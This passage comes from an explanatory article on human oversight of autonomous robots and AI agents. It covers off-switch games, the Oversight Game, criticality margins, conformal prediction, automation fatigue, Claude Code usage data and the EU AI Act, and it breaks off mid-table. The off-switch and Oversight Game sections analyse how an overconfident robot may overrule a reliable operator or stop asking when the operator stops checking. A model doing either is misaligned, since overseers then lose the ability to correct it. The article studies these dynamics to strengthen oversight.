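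For example, suppose a robot receives a penalty of 3 points for asking for approval at a ward door. Going through under supervision carries a penalty of 1 point for the operator's attention, plus 10 each time the operator overrides the robot. Supervision has the lower average penalty if overrides happen less than 20% of the time. The robot starts with a guess at this rate and corrects it with experience. It must get a person's permission before trying a level of autonomy that its current settings forbid, which Basich and colleagues call gated exploration.

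They tested the system in simulation, including on a campus delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors. The colour of a door indicated whether the robot could open it, but the colours meant different things in different buildings. When the robot repeated one delivery, its use of the four levels changed as follows:

| Share of actions | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
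|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| Person supervises | None | 50% | None | None |
| Person approves first | 45.8% | 12.5% | None | None |
| Person does it | 12.5% | 25% | 18.2% | 12.5% |

By episode 150, after about 275 responses from the simulated person, the robot was choosing the most efficient level of autonomy in almost all the situations it could still reach. With random deliveries across the campus, this took about 450 episodes and 375 responses.

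Basich and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the robot will eventually find the best level of autonomy for every situation. The robot must keep encountering every situation, and its estimates of the person's responses must stabilize. The person must answer the same question nearly the same way each time, and the overall pattern of answers must not change over time. The person must also be willing to permit each level on the way to the best one.

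Some of these assumptions would not hold in a hospital. Fires and evacuations are rare, so the robot would learn least about the situations where a mistake is worst. The robot may also be unable to detect what the operator's answers depend on. In one of the researchers' examples, a robot can push doors open but cannot pull them, and it cannot tell which doors need pulling. The operator's correct answers then look random to the robot, so it ends up relying on more help than it would need if it could tell the doors apart.

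"Competence" in this system also means the most efficient level of autonomy given how the person responds, so it depends partly on the person's beliefs. An operator who distrusts a capable robot will keep it at a low level, while a robot whose operator approves everything without looking will learn to expect approval for whatever it proposes.

### Measuring what a mistake would cost

Another approach is to estimate how much would be lost if the machine made a mistake now. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the criticality of a moment as the reward an agent would expect to lose if it took $n$ random actions and then went back to its usual behaviour:

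$$\text{criticality}=E[\text{reward, usual behaviour}]-E[\text{reward, } n \text{ random actions first}]$$

A second of random steering by the hospital robot does almost no harm in an empty corridor but could injure a patient on crutches beside it.

A simulator can estimate the loss from random actions by replaying the same moment many times with different ones, but this is too slow to do live. The researchers therefore use a quick substitute, such as the gap between the probabilities (on a logarithmic scale) that the agent gives to its most and least likely actions. They use about 1,000 simulated moments to work out how the substitute relates to the measured loss, then build a table of safety margins. A safety margin is the number of random actions the agent can take before its expected loss exceeds a limit the user chooses, with about 95% confidence. During live operation, the agent computes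 the substitute and looks up the margin.

In the Atari shooting game Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of one agent's losses. Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of these losses. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier paper by the same team, reports a figure of 22% rather than 47% for an agent trained by a different method. Nobody intervened in these tests, and the figures describe the moment just before the agent's ship was destroyed, when a person might have no time to react.

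The method can still catch dangers that a test of uncertainty alone would miss. *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) shows several moments from the same game. With nothing dangerous nearby, the agent was almost evenly split between moving left and right, at 52% to 48%. With an obstacle approaching from the right, it was 99.9% in favour of moving left. If the agent asked for help only when undecided, it would interrupt a person at the harmless moment but not at the dangerous one. The safety margins correctly distinguished the two, since the loss limit needed to allow four random actions was about 101 points in the first case and 326 in the second. Woods and colleagues present these as case studies and did not test whether the display helped people decide.

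The confidence level holds only if live situations resemble the simulated ones and the simulator can replay them accurately. Criticality also can't show whether the agent's usual behaviour is right, because it only compares that behaviour with random actions. If the hospital robot is confidently taking medicines to the wrong ward, a few random turns would lose almost nothing because the delivery has already gone wrong. The criticality is therefore low, and the system doesn't call an operator. This makes criticality better for deciding when an operator should be watching than for detecting that the robot is wrong.

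### Asking when more than one option remains

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's confidence into a set of plausible answers with a known error rate. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues applied it to robots in a system called KnowNo. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a confidence score. The robot keeps the plausible steps, acts if only one remains, and otherwise asks a person.

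Calibration sets the threshold for "plausible". Suppose the hospital collects 99 past situations in which it knows the right step, and wants the robot's set to include the right step 90% of the time. For each situation, it computes a score of 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the right step. It then takes the 90th smallest score. If this is 0.75, the robot will keep every option with a confidence of at least 0.25.

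At the blocked corridor, the model might give 0.45 to taking the lift, 0.35 to going around through radiology, 0.15 to waiting and 0.05 to pushing forward. Two options pass the 0.25 threshold, so the robot asks a person. If the lift had received 0.80, it would have been the only option above the threshold, and the robot would have taken it without asking.

The guarantee assumes that the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 old ones. Its score is then equally likely to fall at any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the old scores. When it is no larger, the right step is in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate, but a poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks for help more often.

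The guarantee fails if the situations change, for example when the hospital opens a new wing. It also requires the language model to include the right step among the options it lists, and the person to choose that step when asked. Even then, the 90% is an average over all situations, including those where the robot asks. Suppose the robot acts alone in 40 of 100 situations. All ten permitted errors could fall among those 40, so the robot could be wrong in a quarter of the decisions it makes alone.

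Errors also add up over a task. If each of five steps had an independent 90% chance of being right, the task would succeed 59% of the time. KnowNo handles this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps, scoring each sequence by the lowest confidence among its correct steps.

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2025), by Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, later relaxed the assumption that nothing changes. Its robot learns from a person whose behaviour may shift, and adjusts its threshold as answers come in. Because the robot gets answers only some of the time, it gives each one a weight that depends on how likely it was to receive that answer. The guarantee covers the long-run average error rate, not any particular delivery. If the hospital changes its rules, the robot may make a run of mistakes before its threshold has adjusted.

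### Why a machine would defer

These methods estimate when a person's help would be useful, but a machine that pursues a goal also needs an incentive to accept that help. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, studies this using a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to a person, who then either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

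Suppose the hospital robot can take a shortcut through a ward. It estimates a 60% chance that the operator would value the shortcut at 40 points and a 40% chance that the value would be −50. The operator knows which is true.

| Robot's choice | Shortcut is good (60%) | Shortcut is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 40 | −50 | 4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to the operator | 40 | 0 | 24 |

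Deferring is best because the operator allows the good shortcut and stops the bad one. In general, if $U$ is the value of the action, deferring to a perfectly rational person yields the average of $\max(U,0)$. This is never less than the value of acting or switching off, and it is greater whenever the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible. The incentive to defer therefore comes from the robot's uncertainty, and a robot that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by deferring.

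The incentive to defer also depends on the person's judgement. If the operator makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, deferring is worth $24-44e$, which beats acting as long as $e$ is below about 45%. If the robot is instead 90% sure that the shortcut is good, acting is worth 31 and deferring is worth $36-41e$, so the robot should defer only if the operator errs less than about 12% of the time. If the robot's confidence is misplaced, it will overrule an operator who is more reliable than it is. The result therefore does not show that a robot will allow people to switch it off if it has the wrong goal or is too confident in its estimate of the right one.

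The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, instead lets the person and the robot each know something the other doesn't. The robot may then have good reason to act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. The paper also shows that letting the two communicate in a limited way can make the robot defer less.

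This can happen in an invented case where the robot knows which of three errands it is on and the operator knows which corridors are blocked. All nine combinations of errand and blockage are equally likely, and staying put is worth 0.

| Errand | Both corridors blocked | Only north blocked | Only south blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must use the north corridor | −3 | −4 | 12 |
| Must use the south corridor | −3 | 12 | −4 |
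| Can use either corridor | −3 | 6 | 6 |

If the robot can send only a bare request for permission, it does best to ask every time. The operator refuses when both corridors are blocked and agrees otherwise, and the average score is about 3.1 points.

Now suppose the robot can attach one of two signals to its request. The best plan uses one signal for the north errand and the other for the south errand, so that the operator can answer each correctly. This leaves no signal for the flexible errand. Reusing one of the two would confuse the operator about the other errand, so on the flexible errand the robot goes ahead without asking and accepts the loss when both corridors are blocked. The average rises to about 3.7 points, although the robot asks in only two-thirds of cases. With a third signal, it would again ask every time and average 4 points.

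An overseer therefore cannot judge a robot's goals from how often it asks. In this example, the robot's goal stays the same and only the number of available signals changes. A hospital that wants its robots to defer more may do better to let them describe the situation fully than to add a few alarm codes.

### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati's *The Oversight Game* (2025) adds a control layer to an already trained agent that people do not want to retrain. The agent chooses to "play" (act on its own) or "ask", and at the same time the person chooses to "trust" or "oversee". If the agent plays, its action goes ahead. If it asks, the person's choice determines what happens, and oversight can lead to a correction or a shutdown. The game repeats as the situation changes, and both sides learn when to use each option.

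Suppose the hospital robot is about to take a route with an expected loss of 10 points to both sides unless the operator corrects it. Asking costs the robot 1 point and interrupts the operator, which costs the operator 1 point. Overseeing costs the operator another 2. In this invented example, the payoffs are:

| | Operator trusts | Operator oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Robot plays | Robot −10, operator −10 | Robot −10, operator −12 |
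| Robot asks | Robot −11, operator −11 | Robot −1, operator −3 |

If the robot asks and the operator oversees, neither can do better by changing only their own choice. If the route's expected loss were only 0.5 points, the robot would do better to act without asking, and the operator would do better to trust it. So the two can learn to use oversight where it matters, without anyone changing the robot's route planner.

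Overman and Bayati study Markov potential games, in which a single function tracks how much each side gains or loses by changing its own behaviour. They prove that, under a further condition on what the person values, a move towards more autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the person.

The example shows why the further condition matters. Suppose the operator is overseeing and the route's expected loss is 0.5 points. If the robot stops asking, it and the operator each avoid a 1-point penalty and lose 0.5 points, so both gain. But if interruptions don't lower the operator's score, the robot still gains by not asking, while the operator loses 0.5 points. Here the guarantee requires that a question lower the operator's score by at least as much as the robot's. A designer who penalises the robot heavily for every question, to keep it from being a nuisance, can break this condition.

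Overman and Bayati tested the idea in a simulated grid world, where the agent and a simulated person learned to avoid safety violations that the researchers introduced after the agent's original training. Real operators may not learn as steadily as the simulated person did, and a robot that learns while people interrupt it may learn the wrong thing from the interruptions.

The table for the risky route also has a second stable outcome, in which the robot plays and the operator trusts. The robot has no reason to ask because the operator won't check, and the operator has no reason to check because the robot never asks. Both lose 10 points each time, and neither can prevent the loss alone. The hospital could avoid this outcome by requiring the operator to review every request, because the robot would then lose 1 point by asking instead of 10 by going ahead.

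## What happens to the person who takes over

The quality of the operator's decision at the blocked corridor depends partly on what they were doing before they took over. An operator who has driven the robot all morning knows which lift is slow and where porters leave beds, while one who has watched an uneventful screen for two hours has to find this out as the ward's medicines are delayed.

### The steps of a takeover

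Suppose the alert from the blocked corridor reaches an operator who is reading another robot's delivery list. The operator takes 10 seconds to notice it, then 45 seconds to find the robot on the map, open its camera feed and work out why it stopped. Choosing to drive around the bed takes 5 seconds, and driving takes 20. The operator then returns control to the route planner. Understanding the situation takes more than half of the 80 seconds.

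Researchers call this understanding situation awareness. It means noticing the relevant facts, knowing what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. For example, the operator sees a bed, realises that a porter is moving it, and expects it to swing left. Even a skilled operator who misses the porter may steer into the gap that the bed is about to fill.

People who only monitor automation tend to lose situation awareness, and over months they can also lose the skill to do the task by hand. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. A good display may restore awareness within seconds, but restoring skill takes practice.

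### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate a process because they consider people slow or unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not automate, including taking over when the automation fails. These takeovers often come at the most difficult moments in the process, and the operator has had little recent practice.

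Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants. Operators who ran a plant by hand knew its state because every adjustment depended on it, and some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. When an automated plant develops a fault, the operator may have to take over without any such preparation. Watching the screen is a poor substitute, because even motivated people cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge also warned that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had learned over years of manual control, and that their successors would have no chance to learn those skills.

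This doesn't mean that a hospital should automate less. Suppose its operators handle 300 requests a month and get 5% wrong, which is 15 mistakes. Better software then cuts the requests to three a month, all of them unusual, and the operators, now out of practice, get 40% wrong, an average of 1.2 mistakes a month. The hospital is worse off only if each remaining mistake does more than 12.5 times as much harm as an earlier one, which could happen if the earlier mistakes delayed deliveries and the remaining ones injure patients.

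Driving studies suggest that the loss of awareness depends partly on what people do with the attention automation frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a research review, reports that drivers' situation awareness got worse with both kinds of automation if they did something else at the same time. Drivers using cruise control have less opportunity to do something else because they still have to pay attention to the road. The evidence on mental workload is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies of partly automated cars found an unsuitable level of workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

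### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The 2012 final report by the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, describes a handover that surprised the crew at cruising altitude. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings disagreed. As a result, the autopilot disconnected and the flight-control computers switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling.

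The crew could see and hear that the autopilot had disconnected, but they received no message that the computers had detected inconsistent airspeeds. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The probes cleared after about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

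One of the signals, the stall warning, became misleading during the descent because a wrong action silenced it and a correct one set it off again. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. The measured speed had become so low that the computers rejected the data as invalid and stopped the warning. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which is how a crew recovers from a stall, the data became valid and the warning came back.

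The accident shows how an operator can learn that a transfer has happened without learning why. The hospital robot would have the same fault if it reported only "autonomous driving off" when its camera and laser disagreed about an obstacle. A better message might not have saved the aircraft, however. The BEA also found that the crew had no training in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, and other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control.

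### Whether higher levels make failures worse

Laboratory experiments can test how much automation is too much by repeating the same task at different levels of automation, which is impossible with a flight that ended in an accident. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. In this effect, a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails.

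Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results from lowest to highest, and calculated how well the two orders matched. A score of +1 means the measured quantity always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

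| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average rank correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures show how consistent the pattern was, but not how large the effects were. An experiment in which people took two seconds longer to recover counts the same as one in which they took two minutes longer, if both differences were statistically significant. The results also varied considerably. Of the eleven experiments on situation awareness, two found that it improved with more automation, and four found no effect.

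The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice of action. In the hospital, this is the difference between a robot that marks obstacles on a map and one that also picks the route. In the experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. One plausible reason is that people have to keep track of the situation to choose actions themselves. However, only two of the experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a sharp boundary.

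Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and experts in only three. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested whether the effect also occurs among professionals, using licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three levels of computer assistance. With more automation, their situation awareness rose, their workload did not fall, and they handled failures no worse.

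Wickens and colleagues object that the simulator study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant did not close, but the computerised system that helped the crews kept working. In the hospital, this would be like testing operators when a bed blocks the corridor but the route planner still works. More automation should help in that case. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as a faulty route planner, so both sets of results could be correct.

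They also criticise the measurements. The test of situation awareness asked crews which readings mattered, but someone can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a difference in how crews handled failures. The crews' ratings of their own out-of-the-loop problems fitted the lumberjack effect.

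Part of the disagreement is about whether simple experiments can predict anything about complex workplaces. In a separate reply to a critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that complex ones behave in ways nobody can predict from their parts. If they are right, a student's performance in a simplified task is a poor guide to how a reactor crew will perform, but it is also risky to apply results from a reactor crew to hospital operators. Wickens and colleagues accept that the strength of the effect in real workplaces is still an open question. A hospital would learn more by making its own route planner fail in a simulator and comparing how its operators cope at level 5 and level 7.

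### When either side can take control

The meta-analysis compared fixed degrees of automation, so it cannot show who should be able to change the level during a task. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) compared letting an operator, a program or both switch a robot between joystick driving and autonomous navigation. The program compared the robot's progress towards its goal with what an expert planner would achieve, and switched modes if the robot fell too far behind.

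In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one part of the maze, the researchers impaired the robot's autonomous navigation by adding noise to its laser readings. In another, they distracted the operator by asking whether pairs of drawings showed the same object from different angles. The second experiment used a real robot on one floor of a university building. Twelve people searched three areas for hazard signs and stuffed animals that represented disaster victims, then marked what they had found on a floor plan. Poor wireless reception, shiny surfaces and an unexpected box made the driving harder.

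| Who could switch modes | Average time, simulated robot | Average time, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; joystick only | Not part of this comparison | 366 seconds |
| Operator | 419 seconds | 328 seconds |
| Program | 392 seconds | Not tested |
| Either | 374 seconds | 350 seconds |

In the simulator, runs were about 11% faster when both the operator and the program could switch than when only the operator could. Operators also reported a lower workload, scoring 33 instead of 44 on a standard questionnaire. But the operator-only runs came from a study seven months earlier, with the same people and the same maze, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The program also started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, and none for four of the 16 people. Its presence may still have helped, since most participants trusted it to take over if they neglected the robot.

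The result was different on the real robot, where operators were significantly faster when they controlled the switching themselves than when they had only a joystick. When the program could also switch, their times were between the two and not significantly different from either. All 12 people tried every arrangement, in varying order, so practice is a less likely explanation here. With so few people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

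Chiou and colleagues think that the operators and the program were overriding each other. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The program registered this as poor progress towards the centre of the room and switched to autonomous driving, and the operator then switched back. The number of switches fits this account. It rose from about 9 per run when only the operator could switch to about 15 when the program could too, and the program started 3.4 of those. Operators therefore made about 2.6 more switches per run than before, which is consistent with their reversing roughly three-quarters of the program's switches.

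Runs with more interventions by the program also took longer. The interventions may have slowed people down, or the program may have stepped in more often for people who were already struggling. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. Some participants called the program intrusive, and others considered it unnecessary because switching by hand was easy.

The program announced every switch with a spoken message, a notice on the screen and an alarm that sounded like an aircraft's engine-failure warning. Operators could hardly miss the change in control, but they did not learn the reason for it. Giving a reason might have reduced conflict, and a program that could infer the operator's goal might not have intervened at all.

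A simpler solution is to let the person's choice always override the software's. Miller, Gebrekristos and colleagues did this in their 2021 powered-wheelchair study, *An Analysis of Human-Robot Information Streams to Inform Dynamic Autonomy Allocation*. This settles the dispute, but the operator still has to undo unwanted switches. It also prevents the software from helping someone who is wrong or can no longer respond. The hospital could let the robot take control when its connection to the operator drops and have it ask first in other cases.

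### How many machines one person can supervise

Each takeover also keeps the operator from attending to other machines. Roboticists call the number of robots one person can manage "fan-out", and estimate it by comparing how long a robot can run unattended with how long each intervention takes. The limit was 15 robots with the 20-second confirmations in the earlier example, but it falls to three if each request needs the full 80-second takeover.

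Even three is optimistic, because requests do not arrive evenly. Two robots may stop at the same moment, and the operator who helps one loses track of the other. A takeover also requires much more situation awareness than a quick answer to a well-described question. A hospital that plans its staffing around the average confirmation will therefore have too few operators when several robots need driving. Shortening the 45 seconds the operator spends working out what happened would help more than faster driving.

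The time between requests varies far more for software agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Half of these periods lasted less than about 45 seconds. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. A person who runs several such agents may have to answer one every few seconds while another works unwatched for most of an hour.

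### Approving and interrupting AI agents

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

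Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Users' reasons for interrupting partly support this interpretation. In about a third of cases, they supplied missing technical information or a correction. But in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

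In requests from Anthropic's business customers, people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come from more experienced users. On its most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking is useful only if it stops at the right moments, which the study did not establish.

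The figures come from one company, which used its own model to classify the data. They measure how often users interrupt but not how many mistakes users miss, so a user who interrupts 9% of turns might be catching nearly every serious error or very few.

Approval rates have the same weakness. Suppose the hospital's operator reviews 200 proposed routes in a week, two of which are unsafe. A careful operator approves 99% of them and one who clicks "approve" without looking approves 100%, so their records look almost identical. People who face long runs of harmless requests can drift from careful review to automatic clicking, which researchers call approval fatigue. They can be exposed to this for many hours, since Claude Code's users now average 20 hours a week with it, according to a later Anthropic report.

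### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to these agents. They argue that supervising an agent weakens the abilities that supervision requires. A programmer who reviews an agent's code writes less of their own, so they gradually get worse at finding the agent's mistakes. The agent also produces plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can examine them, so reviewers take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, may treat a plan as a reliable account of what the agent will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

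The paper describes a risk that Bainbridge's factories did not have. Developers often train language models on human reactions, and a tired reviewer may approve whatever sounds confident. If developers treat this approval as a sign of good work, training will favour confident, easily skimmed output, which makes careful review even less likely. This could happen even if nobody intended it. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not measure it in a deployed agent.

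One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine assess a page, while people using an agent have to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Anthropic's figures partly support the objection, since experienced users do change how they supervise, but the figures cannot show whether those users have become better or worse at catching errors.

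Some people expect better explanations and activity logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but say that a tired person may not read them and that they can increase misplaced trust. Another objection is that well-aligned AI will eventually make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on people's preferences cannot fix the problem if people prefer fluent, agreeable answers that discourage checking.

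Decades of research on automation support the claim of short-term fatigue and inattention. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. The paper relies partly on users' own accounts and on a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay differs from supervising an agent, and weaker connectivity does not by itself show a lasting loss of skill. Long-term studies would need to test the same reviewers repeatedly, with and without the agent.

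The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose are worth trying even if the damage turns out to be temporary. The hospital could ask the operator to choose a route before seeing the robot's proposal, so that the proposal can't influence the choice. It could have operators drive some deliveries by hand each week and limit how long anyone monitors. It could also insert a few unsafe routes among the real requests, with the motors locked so that an approval does no harm. If the operator approved six out of ten of these routes, the hospital would know that the operator's approvals offered little protection.

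Such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge staff instead of improving the system. Operators might also learn to recognise the planted routes, which would raise their scores without improving how they review real ones. The paper does not test its remedies together. Early evidence also suggests that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

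### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

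These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

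A stop button and a trained operator do not show that the operator would notice a fault in time, even though they may look like compliance. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) make this point about military agents, whose makers often promise human oversight, in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They argue that agents can weaken the operator's understanding of the system and shorten the time available to intervene. Testing the machine alone cannot reveal this, because effective supervision depends on the person and the machine together.

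Richard and colleagues add that people can learn how far to rely on a system only if its performance is reasonably stable. An agent that stores memories from earlier work may behave differently a month later without a software update. The hospital would then have to repeat its takeover tests regularly, even with the same robot and staff.

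## Value estimates between learning modules, and the effect of human intervention

A robot that keeps learning while it works learns partly from the operator's interventions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. It learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring, both immediately and later, and increasingly picks the actions with the highest estimates.

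Researchers call these estimates Q-values. A discount factor usually makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, 10 points count as 9 if they arrive one step later and as 8.1 if two steps later.

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) used Q-values as the signals between modules. Each module has its own reward and learns its own Q-values. It sends the arbitrator a value for every possible action, and the arbitrator picks the action with the highest total across modules.

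Value estimates give the arbitrator more information than a single recommendation from each module. Suppose the speed module rates three corridors 6, 5 and 1, and the clearance module, which rewards keeping a distance from people, rates them 1, 5 and 6. If each module reported only its highest-rated corridor, the arbitrator would have to overrule one of them. With all the ratings, it can add them to get 7, 10 and 7, and choose the second corridor, which neither module rated highest. Each module can also leave out whatever doesn't affect its own reward, which sometimes makes its learning problem much smaller.

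The sum is meaningful only if all the modules use the same scale. If designers double the speed module's rewards, its Q-values double, and so does its influence on the arbitrator. Someone at the hospital therefore has to decide how much delay is as bad as one near miss.

### Explaining a choice by its parts

Because the total is a sum, a person can see what each part contributed. At the blocked corridor, the modules might send these values:

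| | Speed | Clearance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct corridor | 8 | −5 | 3 |
| Detour | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Detour minus direct corridor | −3 | +6 | +3 |

The detour wins 6 to 3 because it gains 6 points on clearance and loses only 3 on speed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) calls the last row a reward difference explanation. The paper's method, reward decomposition, splits one agent's reward into meaningful types and learns a Q-value for each.

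With many reward types, the full row becomes hard to read, so the researchers also define a minimal sufficient explanation. It contains the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, and the fewest disadvantages that show why every one of those advantages is needed. Suppose a different detour compares with the direct corridor as follows:

| Clearance | Quiet | Floor wear | Speed | Battery | Lift use |
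|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | +4 | +1 | −7 | −1 | −1 |

The disadvantages add up to 9 points. Clearance alone doesn't outweigh them, but clearance and quiet together come to 10, so the explanation includes both. Without quiet, the remaining 6 points would not outweigh the loss of 7 on speed. Speed alone therefore shows why both advantages are necessary, and the operator can ignore the other three types. In the two-type example, the explanation needs both types, so it leaves nothing out.

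Juozapaitis and colleagues used these displays to inspect trained agents. In the game Lunar Lander, an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently. Designers often add small "shaping" rewards to help the agent learn, such as rewards for flying slowly or approaching the landing pad. The displays showed that these rewards determined the agents' choices almost entirely, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. The agents landed safely, so their scores alone would not have revealed this.

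The display also exposed a software fault that made one agent predict large positive values for reward types that could only be penalties. The researchers traced the error to the program that adjusted the neural network. This program produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) extended value decomposition to actor-critic algorithms, another broad class of learning algorithms, to help designers find out why an agent was failing.

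### When each module expects to get its way

The numbers can also explain a choice correctly while describing a future that will never happen. Suppose the robot has time for only one delivery. Going left is worth 10 to the medicine module, going right is worth 10 to the linen module, and waiting one step discounts either delivery by 0.9. If each module assumes that the robot will do what it wants next, the values are:

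| | Medicine module | Linen module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go right | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The robot waits, faces the same choice again and never moves. A reward difference explanation would show that waiting loses 1 point on medicine and gains 9 on linen compared with going left. This is why the arbitrator chose to wait, and it might persuade an operator, but the two modules' estimates of 9 for waiting can't both come true.

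*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls such a situation an attractor. Random tie-breaking doesn't help, because an attractor can occur without a tie. If the linen were worth only 1.2 points, waiting would score 0.9 × 11.2, or about 10.1, and the robot would still wait rather than deliver medicine worth 10. The robot may also look busy while it is stuck, because it can keep moving between several attractors without ever finishing a delivery.

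Juozapaitis and colleagues found a similar failure in a trained agent. Their Cliffworld is a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure, and reaching the treasure ends the game. One agent stood directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. The module that learned the value of gold predicted that the agent would collect some after each bump, and the treasure module predicted that it would collect the treasure afterwards. Walking into the wall therefore scored higher than taking the treasure.

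### Learning from what the robot does

The fault lies in one term of the learning rule. After the robot takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and reaches situation $s'$, module $j$ updates its estimate:

$$Q_j(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_j(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,r_j+\gamma\,Q_j(s',a')\,]$$

Here $r_j$ is the module's reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The module must also assume some next action, $a'$, and the methods differ in which one they use:

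| Method | Assumed next action |
|---|---|
| Separate Q-learning | The one this module likes best |
| Sarsa | The one the robot actually takes |
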